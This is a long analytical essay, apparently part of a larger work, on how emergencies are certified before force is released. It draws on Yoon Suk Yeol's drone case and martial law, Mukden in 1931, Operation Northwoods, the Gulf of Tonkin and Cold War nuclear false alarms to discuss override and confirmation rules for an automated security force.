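Yoon declared martial law without a North Korean attack. In a televised address late on 3 December, he accused liberal legislators of being "anti-state" forces sympathetic to North Korea. Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* lists his other complaints, chiefly that the opposition had impeached senior officials and cut his government's budget. These were disputes between a president and a legislature, and Article 77 required him to show that they amounted to something like war.

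Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Legislators broke through and voted to overturn martial law, and the Cabinet lifted it about six hours after the declaration. Davidson noted that the troops had obeyed only half-heartedly. The Assembly then impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court found no sign of an emergency that could justify the decree, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal rebaja a 23 años la condena al expresidente surcoreano* (2026).

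In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, finding that he had declared martial law to paralyse the National Assembly. He has appealed, and the Seoul High Court expects to rule in January 2027. The drone case was tried separately because it concerned what Yoon and his officials did before the declaration.

### The June 2026 verdict

On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison for abuse of power and for "benefiting the enemy", an offence that covers acts harming South Korea's military interests. The defence minister also received 30 years, five more than prosecutors had asked for, and Yeo received 15. The drone commander received a suspended sentence of three years, partly because he did not seem to have known the operation's real purpose.

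The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the defendants had set out to provoke either an armed incident, such as a local conflict, or a security crisis caused by rising military tension. The second possibility matters because it means the planners did not need North Korea to open fire. A frightening enough stand-off might have been enough, and it would have left them more room to exaggerate.

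The court held that the operation had wasted military resources, put soldiers and civilians at greater risk and leaked military secrets. The drones lacked the military's anti-hacking encryption equipment, so North Korea could work out from a crashed drone where it had taken off and which way it had flown. The defendants asked the court to take into account that no serious attack had followed. The court refused, because the defendants had not caused North Korea's restraint and the minister had kept ordering flights over his officers' objections.

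### The appeal and the dispute over harm

On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced the sentences to 23 years for Yoon and the minister and 10 for Yeo. It agreed with the trial court about the defendants' purpose. In its view, they needed a situation they could present as comparable to war, so that when Yoon declared martial law he could persuade the public and the military would follow.

Press accounts differ on what the High Court decided about harm to military interests. 박's headline quotes the court as finding none, whereas The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*, a Reuters report, states that the operation harmed them in various ways. The High Court held most of the hearings in private because the evidence included military secrets, and it had not published its judgment when it ruled.

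The legal test helps reconcile the reports. The High Court held that benefiting the enemy requires actual harm, not just the creation of a danger. It therefore acquitted the defendants on the part of the charge that concerned the risk to lives and property, as Segye Ilbo's *윤석열, ‘북한 무인기 작전’ 혐의 2심 징역 23년…7년 감형* explained. But it did find some actual harm. Pressian's *윤석열, '평양무인기 작전' 2심 징역 23년…1심보다 7년 감형* quotes the court's finding that the operation used up forces unnecessarily, made them less available for a real emergency and added to the troops' fatigue. The headline claiming there was no actual harm cannot describe the whole ruling, because the court upheld a conviction for an offence that it said required such harm.

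Reports also appear to conflict over the leaked secrets. OhmyNews quotes the judges as listing leaked secrets among the damage when they explained the sentence. 조, in *윤석열 전 한국 대통령, ‘평양 무인기’ 항소심서 징역 23년*, reports that the judges found too little evidence that the defendants had known a leak was bound to happen. Both reports can be right, because a court can find that secrets leaked without finding that the defendants knew they would.

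The High Court had other reasons for the shorter sentences besides its narrower reading of harm. It treated abuse of power and benefiting the enemy as a single offence. It gave some credit because no armed clash had followed, which the trial court had refused to do, and it took account of a seven-year sentence Yoon had already received in another case.

One of the three judges, Min Seong-cheol, dissented. He agreed with the majority that the flights were meant to create the conditions for martial law, so he regarded them as preparation for the insurrection. He thought a separate prosecution charged Yoon twice for the same crime, and that the court should have dismissed it. The majority replied that the flights and the insurrection happened at different times and places and harmed different interests.

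Lawyers for Yoon and the minister said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. They still argue that the operation was a legitimate response to North Korean provocations.

### Why a provoked attack would pass a test of authenticity

If North Korea had answered the October flights by shelling a South Korean border post, accurate sensors would have recorded a real attack without showing that the flights had provoked it.

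A judge would have needed South Korea's own orders and flight records to discover that, and officials had reasons to hide them. Prosecutors accused the drone commander of telling subordinates to falsify records, though the High Court acquitted him and the minister of some of the concealment charges. The trial court convicted Yeo of helping to hide the operation. After one of the command's drones crashed in South Korea on 12 October, he asked for the wreckage and the photographs taken as evidence, arguing that the drone belonged to the South Korean military, according to 高 (2026), in *法院：“平壤无人机行动是在朝鲜没有飘送垃圾气球时，并非应对挑衅*.

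Secrecy also has legitimate uses. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended his silence to the parliamentary committee by saying that putting psychological pressure on an opponent depends on it. An honest military might give the same answer, so a refusal to confirm an operation proves little. In October 2024 the most direct public claim about who had sent the drones came from North Korea, and it was largely true. But a South Korean official would have had good reason to distrust that source, and so would an AI model that weighed sources by their past reliability.

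The special counsel compared the plan with earlier "north wind" operations, a Korean term for using North Korea to influence politics in the South. He described those as prearranged sparring that carried no danger of war. An investigator might find signs that the two sides had coordinated a prearranged clash, but a provoked attack leaves no such evidence on the opponent's side, because the opponent acts for its own reasons and need not know that anyone wants it to attack.

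Even if their president had provoked the attack, South Korean troops under fire would have had to defend themselves. But whether to return fire at the border is a separate question from whether soldiers should surround the legislature in Seoul. The trial court held that deliberately creating an emergency in order to declare martial law directly contradicts the purpose of that power. This gives a certifier a legal reason to refuse the declaration even when the attack is real. The certifier can use it only if somebody reveals the provocation in time, and in this case the verdict came 18 months after martial law had ended.

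### When the certifier is also the beneficiary

The operation failed to produce an attack, and Yoon declared martial law anyway. Nobody had to confirm his claim of an emergency before he acted, and he stood to gain from making it. Article 77 limited what he could lawfully do, but on the night of 3 December he was the one judging whether its conditions were met. Those conditions began to constrain him only when other people could act on their own view of the facts, first in the Assembly and later in the courts.

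This makes it less obvious why the planners wanted a North Korean attack. The High Court concluded that they needed one to persuade the public and the troops. A soldier who believes that war has broken out may obey orders that he would question in peacetime. The failure to provoke an attack may therefore have weakened the declaration, because Yoon had to justify it with complaints about budgets and impeachments instead. Nobody knows how the troops would have behaved after a real attack, and some might still have hesitated.

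A president whose automated force acted on his word alone would not need to persuade troops, and he could look for a crisis to show the courts after the force had taken control. If the force instead required confirmation from someone outside his control, he would again have a reason to provoke a real attack, because that person, even if honest, would confirm it.

The Assembly's vote worked faster than any other part of the Korean system, but it depended on legislators getting past soldiers and police into the building. A blockade of machines could have been much harder to break. The criminal trials came too late to help that night, and they took place only because martial law had failed. The trial court made a similar point about the danger of war, saying that a crime of this kind can kill large numbers of people or bring down the state, and that by then there may be no practical way to punish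 anyone.

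## Mukden, 1931, and the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: a staged attack and a misreported one

The South Korean planners hoped that North Korea would carry out a real attack. In Manchuria in 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an attack themselves, setting off an explosion on a railway they were guarding and blaming Chinese troops. In 1964, the United States bombed North Vietnam in response to a naval attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened, although many of the people who reported it seem to have believed it was real.

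### The explosion at Mukden

The Japanese-owned South Manchurian Railway ran through north-east China, and Japan had kept troops in the region since 1905 to protect it. On the night of 18 September 1931, Lieutenant Suemori Kawamoto, from one of the guard units, set off a small charge on the line near Mukden, now Shenyang, causing little damage. Army leaders blamed Chinese soldiers, called the explosion the latest in a series of anti-Japanese outrages, and immediately sent their troops into action.

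The officers' job made the deception easier. They guarded the line, so they had access to it and would have been the first people asked about what had happened there. If a local commander's report of an attack on his own post were enough to trigger an override, officers like these could trigger it themselves.

The Chinese response did not fit the Japanese story well. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese commander in Manchuria, spent that evening as a guest at the British legation in Peking. Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932* recounts that he came home to news that the Japanese had occupied Mukden and killed at least eighty Chinese soldiers. He immediately told his troops to return their weapons to the depot and not to retaliate, but this did not slow the Japanese advance. Such an order would be unusual for an army that had just begun a planned attack, though it does not prove the Japanese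 story false, since a few Chinese soldiers might have set the charge without orders.

The officers also acted before the government in Tokyo could decide anything. On 19 September, Japan's delegate told the Council of the League of Nations that his government had taken all possible steps to contain a local incident. Meanwhile, the army was spreading the fighting to towns as far away as Changchun and Kirin. By one contemporary count, the army's actions contradicted the delegate's assurances on six occasions. He may have been conveying his government's sincere intentions, but they had little effect on the troops. By the end of February 1932 the army had conquered Manchuria, where Japan set up the puppet state of Manchukuo.

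### What the Lytton Commission could establish

Japan itself proposed that the League send a commission of enquiry, and the Council agreed on 10 December 1931, according to the Lytton Report. The five-member commission, led by the British politician Lord Lytton, reached Shanghai on 14 March 1932, almost six months after the explosion and about two weeks after the invasion had ended.

Japanese officials then delayed the commission by refusing to let its Chinese assessor, Wellington Koo, into Manchuria. They argued that his presence would cause unrest because he had once advised Zhang. Lytton would not go without him, and the members eventually entered in three groups, as *Itinerary of the Commission* describes. They finished their report on 4 September 1932, and the League published it in October. By then Japan had formally recognised Manchukuo. The Spectator's *Peaceful Manchukuo* complained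 that Japan was also trying to delay publication.

The commission gave both the Japanese and the Chinese versions of the night. According to *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary from 1932, the commission concluded that the Japanese operations "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". It accepted that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves, and it did not accuse the Japanese of causing the explosion. It could reject the justification without determining who was responsible for the explosion, because slight damage to a railway does not justify capturing a city.

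A League committee repeated the finding in February 1933. United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria* reported the committee's view that even legitimate self-defence does not free a country from its obligations under the League's Covenant. The committee also found that political considerations lay behind the later operations, which had given Japan control of all the important towns. An override could be limited by the same distinction between self-defence and wider operations, so that a confirmed attack on a railway might release enough force to defend the railway but not to take Changchun.

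The Japanese Government complained in its reply to the report that the commission had disregarded information from "unimpeachable sources", such as Japan's own representatives, and given too much credit to obscure ones. The League adopted the report anyway. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945.

### Operation Northwoods

Officers far from their capital staged the Mukden attack, but senior commanders have also proposed staged incidents. In March 1962, according to the National Security Archive (2001), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the United States, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a memorandum on pretexts for invading Cuba. The official who ran the government's secret Cuba project had requested it. The plan, codenamed Operation Northwoods, included a simulated loss of an aircraft.

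The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) wanted to give the United States "justifiable grievances" and make Cuba's government look rash and unpredictable. They thought this would work only while they could be reasonably certain that invading Cuba would not directly involve the Soviet Union.

Civilian leaders did not adopt the proposals. They had the chance to refuse because the American chiefs had asked for permission, which the Kwantung Army's officers had not done. A requirement for outside approval protects against a staged incident only if the force cannot move without it. An agreement rule built into the machines would provide that protection until somebody activated the override.

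### The Gulf of Tonkin, 2 to 4 August 1964

Two years later, McNamara had to judge whether an attack on American ships had really happened. The United States was supporting two secret operations off North Vietnam. Navy destroyers sailed along the coast to intercept radio and radar signals, while South Vietnamese commandos, with American planning and training, raided the coast in fast boats. Robert Hanyok studied the incident as a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, he finds that Washington did not expect the North Vietnamese to connect the two operations.

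On the night of 30 July, commandos fired on two North Vietnamese islands. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the destroyer Maddox, which had been patrolling near one of the islands. This attack undoubtedly happened, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) stresses. The Maddox fired first, with three warning shots, although President Lyndon Johnson's administration insisted that the North Vietnamese had. The destroyer and carrier aircraft damaged all three boats, and the Maddox was left with a single bullet hole.

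Johnson did not retaliate. No Americans had been hurt, and intercepted messages showed that the boats had received conflicting orders, including one to turn back, so a local commander might have acted on impulse. The commando raids had probably helped provoke the attack, but Hanyok does not suggest that Washington wanted one, whereas the South Korean planners did. Johnson sent the Maddox back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and announced that American forces would destroy any attacker.

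On 4 August, American Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, intercepted part of a message telling North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" that night. They sent a top-priority warning of a possible attack on the destroyers. The intercepted text did not mention a target, and the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" could also mean a journey.

Staff at a Navy listening post in San Miguel, in the Philippines, read the same message as an instruction to refuel a damaged boat. Because that seemed unimportant, they gave their report a low priority, and it went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. The two teams had worked separately and disagreed, but the alarming interpretation arrived first because it was ranked higher. An agreement rule could fail in the same way if it let the force act once a warning arrived, without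 waiting for the slower readers.

The destroyers' crews now expected an attack. At 9:34 p.m. a contact appeared on the Maddox's radar 9,800 yards away, approaching at nearly 40 knots. When it turned at 6,200 yards, the crew concluded that it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese instructions called for launching from less than 1,000 yards. The ships opened fire and began swerving to avoid torpedoes.

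Over the next two hours the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts that came and went. The crews reported more than two dozen torpedoes. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, and his officers eventually realised that their own manoeuvres were causing the sonar reports. When a destroyer turned sharply, its rudders reflected the noise of its propellers, and the sonar operators mistook the sound for a torpedo.

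A doubtful radar contact made the ships swerve, and the swerving produced the sonar contacts that seemed to confirm it. The agreement between radar and sonar was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two different kinds of sensor would normally be. The Turner Joy's own sonar detected no torpedoes all night. Pilots overhead repeatedly flew to where the radar showed boats, dropped flares and found nothing. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* quotes James Stockdale, one of the pilots, as saying "there were no boats."

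### Herrick's doubts and the order to strike

Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick reported: "Entire action leaves many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning." He recommended a thorough aerial search for wreckage in the morning. In another message he said the Maddox had never positively identified a boat.

Johnson approved air strikes within three hours of the end of the firing, while it was still night in the gulf. He was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish senator who would have benefited if Johnson had hesitated. But McNamara did not want the aircraft to attack until he knew what had happened. That afternoon in Washington, he talked with Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, about the possibility that there had been no attack.

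An NSA translation of what appeared to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle settled the matter. It included the sentence "we sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay." In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok quotes a transcript of Sharp telling a general in Washington that this "pins it down better than anything so far." McNamara then let the strikes go ahead.

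McNamara and the Joint Chiefs gave five reasons for believing in the attack:

- A searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy.
- Sailors had seen the lights of a boat's cockpit.
- A North Vietnamese boat had fired at two American aircraft.
- North Vietnam had reported losing two boats.
- Admiral Sharp had concluded that the attack was real.

The reports about the aircraft and the lost boats came from the same NSA translation. Sharp had also relied on that translation, so three of the five reasons depended on one document. The other two were disputed sightings. Counting the reasons without tracing their sources would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

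On 5 August, carrier aircraft hit almost all of North Vietnam's naval installations. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with only two senators voting against it. A State Department official had drafted a resolution in June, and the administration had shelved it until a better opportunity came. The draft let the president judge how serious a threat in Southeast Asia was and decide what force it required. Congress had therefore let the person who wanted the power also certify the need for it. Johnson told an aide that the resolution was like his grandmother's nightshirt because it covered everything. A few days after the incident, he remarked that the sailors had just been "shooting at flying fish".

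### What the intercepts showed

NSA kept Hanyok's 2001 study secret until late 2005. He concludes from the intercepts that no attack took place on 4 August and that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging two boats damaged two days earlier. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the boats in its warning were waiting for a tow. Instead of withdrawing the warning, NSA suggested that other boats had come from a base further south, but the boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes and could not have covered the distance in time.

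Hanyok also compares the intercepts from 2 and 4 August. American listeners picked up tracking reports, attack orders and conversations between boats on 2 August, but none during the supposed battle on 4 August. They also detected no North Vietnamese radar that night, even though the boats would have had to find two destroyers far out at sea in the dark. A North Vietnamese summary of recent fighting, intercepted on 6 August, covered 2 and 5 August but did not mention the night of the 4th.

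The translation that persuaded Sharp was faulty. San Miguel had rendered its key phrase as "sacrificed two comrades", which fits the casualties of 2 August, but NSA changed "comrades" to "ships", although the Vietnamese words are quite different. NSA also seems to have joined two separate messages. The one about lost comrades probably described the earlier battle. The other described aircraft falling into the sea and was probably based on a distant view of American flares.

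The timing of the supposed battle report was also wrong. The North Vietnamese had logged it at 10:42 p.m., about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and while they were still shooting. Someone would have had to write it and encrypt it by hand before then, and headquarters probably had to receive it from a boat before sending it on. NSA did not flag these times in its translation. Officials in Washington received the translation after the firing had stopped and took it to be an account of the battle that had just ended.

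In October 1964, NSA produced an official chronology of the incident. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack of 4 August, but the chronology used only six, all of which could suggest that North Vietnam had aggressive intentions. It omitted the other 53, which included reports on the salvage work and signs that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were.

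Earlier NSA summaries had also taken fragments out of context. One quoted a message as saying that a North Vietnamese officer "had met the enemy". The North Vietnamese had sent the original message hours after the supposed battle, to instruct a boat on what to do when it met the enemy. Another summary claimed that two aircraft, probably North Vietnamese, had shadowed the destroyers. In the original, a merchant ship had reported two propeller planes coming to look at it, and Hanyok thinks the planes were probably American.

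The decision to strike depended much more on the mistaken warning and the faulty translation than on the omission of evidence. NSA finished the chronology two months after the air strikes, so its omissions cannot explain them. Much of the evidence was also unavailable before the strikes. NSA asked its listening posts for all their intercepts only on 7 August, the day Congress voted, and some reports arrived days after the event. The omissions mattered later, because they kept people from discovering the mistake.

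### An honest error or a deliberate one

According to a newspaper report that History News Network reposted as *Robert J. Hanyok*, people familiar with Hanyok's study said that NSA officers had distorted intelligence to cover up their mistakes. Another copy of the report, Açık Radyo's *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*, adds that Hanyok thought the first misreading was probably an honest mistake.

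Hanyok is more cautious about motive. He blames individuals within NSA, not Johnson or McNamara, and finds no fabricated intercepts and no conspiracy at all levels. He thinks the staff believed the Navy had been attacked and explained away evidence to the contrary. Fewer than ten people ran the crisis centre, on shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. They were unsure whether the key message concerned that night's events, and settled the question with what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". He doubts that fatigue or political pressure explains the selection of evidence, because it continued for weeks after the crisis. In 2006 he called the selection "most likely deliberate", though he acknowledged that no single document proves this.

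Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, defended the agency in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that no attack had happened but denied that NSA had skewed or withheld anything. He argued that most analysts sincerely believed on 4 August that the intercepts were evidence of an attack. When doubts arose, they struggled to reconcile the messages with reports from sailors who insisted they had been attacked. He said NSA had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and that even the uncertainty over "comrades" had reached Johnson. He considered the chronology an internal history. NSA might have destroyed the missing original text of the key message in routine disposal, he suggested, or passed it to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

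Hanyok replied that the missing items included finished reports, which NSA would normally have kept, and that the directors of two intelligence agencies had received a request for a joint review before the chronology appeared. He also disputed Giles's claim that the intercepts had not been the deciding factor. Giles had attributed that statement to McNamara, but a friendly senator made it at a 1968 hearing, and McNamara only agreed.

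Giles's strongest point is that the rival translation did reach top officials, but it did little good. Johnson recalled experts telling him that "two comrades" could mean either two men or two boats, which Hanyok says is wrong. Nobody seems to have checked the Vietnamese text. Sharp had treated the "comrades" version as a reason for doubt until the "ships" version arrived. Officials can receive all the evidence and still be misled by the part that someone presents as conclusive.

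Some people still believed in the attack decades later. The naval magazine Proceedings (2010) published statements from sailors who had seen lights and from two pilots who had seen gun flashes on the water. Giles pointed out that the lack of intercepted attack orders does not by itself prove that no attack occurred, but Hanyok's argument also rests on intercepts that showed the North Vietnamese navy busy towing its damaged boats.

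The motive for the misreporting is disputed, but it makes little difference to the danger from an override. If the mistake was honest, force can be released on false evidence even when no faction is trying to bring that about. A faction with access to the same reports would not have needed to forge any, because it could have passed on the six that helped its case and withheld the other 53.

### What a certifier could have checked

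At Mukden, a certifier who asked only whether an explosion had occurred would have confirmed the emergency. The certifier would also have needed to know who caused it, but the army making the accusation controlled the site. An outside inspector might have arrived in days instead of months, but would still have had to get past the soldiers who staged the incident. Until an inspector could examine the site, it would have been safest to assume that a small explosion of unknown origin justified only a small response.

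In the Gulf of Tonkin, the certifier had to find out whether an attack had happened at all, and adding reviewers did not help much. Navy commands in the Pacific studied the incident within weeks and confirmed the attack, as did a Defense Department team that interviewed pilots and crews. When a Senate committee investigated in 1968, it received the contents of NSA's chronology, and McNamara told it that the signals intelligence was "unimpeachable", the same word the Japanese government had used for its own sources. Many senators were sceptical but lacked the reports that could have settled the question. When another Senate committee asked in 1975, NSA deliberately gave it the same material.

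Three AI models reading NSA's chronology would have been in the senators' position. A careful model might have noticed that the chronology contained no attack orders and refused approval, but it would have needed all the intercepts, including the original Vietnamese, to discover the salvage operation. This is a reason to require agencies to preserve and share raw data.

A second false alarm in the same waters shows how a short delay can help prevent a mistaken strike. On 18 September 1964, the crews of two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Commanders again prepared a retaliatory strike, but the Joint Chiefs also ordered a search for debris the next morning. Searchers found no wreckage or oil, and the strike never took place. The search may not have been the only reason, since Johnson no longer needed an incident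 to obtain his resolution. Herrick had requested the same check in August, and it would have taken only a few hours.

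## False attack warnings in nuclear command, and the Soviet Perimeter system

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to check a warning, whereas in September 1964 the Joint Chiefs could wait until morning for a search of the sea. During the Cold War, a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine could have arrived sooner. Sensors and computers therefore raise the alarm, and they have repeatedly done so when there was no attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon as early as 1960, and the warning system reported a missile attack.

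### Two kinds of sensor

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described how the United States detected missiles. Satellites picked up the infrared radiation from a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. This practice of requiring two types of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology.

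Different kinds of sensors tend to make different mistakes. Things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared radiation like a missile's, but a radar will not find them flying towards North America. Radars can mistake other objects for missiles. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Another radar might have tracked the same object, but a satellite looking for the flame of a launch should have found nothing.

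Satellites and radars can confirm a missile launch, but not the reason for it. Both would have been right to report a launch on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The early flight path of one seemed to lead towards the United States.

Four American command posts evaluated such reports. One was NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, under a mountain in Colorado. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

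The posts discussed doubtful readings by conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls, plus 78 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, they convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these between January 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

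### An exercise on the live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive later put the total shown at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But all four relied on a common input, the false warning sent by NORAD's computer, so they did not confirm the attack independently.

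Officers discovered the error by checking the sensors directly. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different starting point.

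By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board. Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. According to Wright, bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had much better access to the facts, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

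According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live display. This account is more puzzling than newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated."

Of all the alarms, this one came closest to a forgery. People had written the scenario to resemble a Soviet attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Brown then forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. NORAD also built a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

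### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

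Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers changed in ways that no real attack would explain. The figures also differed from post to post, which had not happened in November. Random faults tend to leave such contradictions, which a forger would try to avoid.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The routine for such a conference included preparing Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. That plane took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

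On the afternoon of 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find its source. Bomber crews started their engines again, although officers could see that the sensors showed no attack. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference, and the president's command plane did not move.

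The error was in the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to test the lines. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with twos. Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again, but a later analysis by a contractor and NORAD's engineers identified the chip as the cause.

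Hart and Goldwater described several changes. NORAD removed the missile counts from its test messages and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. It also installed a display so that its staff could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

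Brzezinski told his colleague Robert Gates that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and had then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because of the hour, and because the chip fault that month turned zeros into twos, which fits the figure of 2,200 but not 250.

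### How much comfort to take from the checks

Brown was considerably reassured by the false alarm of November 1979, because people had caught the computer's mistake. After the false alarms of May and June 1980, he told Carter that the situation was very serious, according to the National Security Archive. He still argued that human safeguards would prevent any irretrievable action in another false alarm. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war.

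The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the organisation that had let such faults spread. A false alarm during a crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, might have led to a more dangerous response. Wright also attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to the fairly calm relations with Moscow at the time. A faction faking an alarm would have no reason to choose a calm day, and if it raised tensions first, officers might be more likely to believe the alarm.

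A false alarm can produce real military movements. When American crews started their engines, Soviet officers might have detected the activity and begun their own preparations. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out. He said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, since the June alarms had left some confusion even after everyone knew they were false. The senators also recommended that one commander decide whether the country is under attack and another respond. They found little formal study of separating the two roles, but nobody they asked disagreed with the idea. The equivalent in an emergency override would be a certifier who does not command the force, whereas Yoon held both roles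 when he declared martial law.

### Five missiles, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov later told the BBC that the screen in front of him "turned bright red", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Relations with Washington were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean aircraft on 1 September, killing 269 people.

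Petrov had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported this one as a false alarm. Physics Today recounts that he reasoned the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, which confirmed the judgement he had already made.

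Petrov's argument about the number of missiles would not have exposed every false alarm. The false attack shown on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was as large as anyone could have expected, and a forger who knew his reasoning would have invented more missiles. The radars were a better check because they did not depend on assumptions about what a real attack would look like.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives reasons for caution about the common belief that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that an alarm like Petrov's could have started the chain of decisions leading to retaliation. But the next step after a confirmed alarm was a conference call among the leaders, who would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. According to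 Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, they might not have retaliated against a single missile at all.

The Soviet Union could plan to wait because it expected enough of its weapons to survive. In one Soviet document, planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A force that can survive a first strike has less need to act on an unconfirmed warning. Designers of an automated security force could likewise accept a slower override if the force and the people it protected could survive the delay.

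Soviet engineers' response to the 1983 alarm is much harder to trace than the American repairs. Podvig notes that there are virtually no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that most of the evidence comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews.

### Accidents multiply, but costs add

All of these alarms were accidents, so they show that cross-checks can catch errors, but not how well those checks would work against a faction that had studied them.

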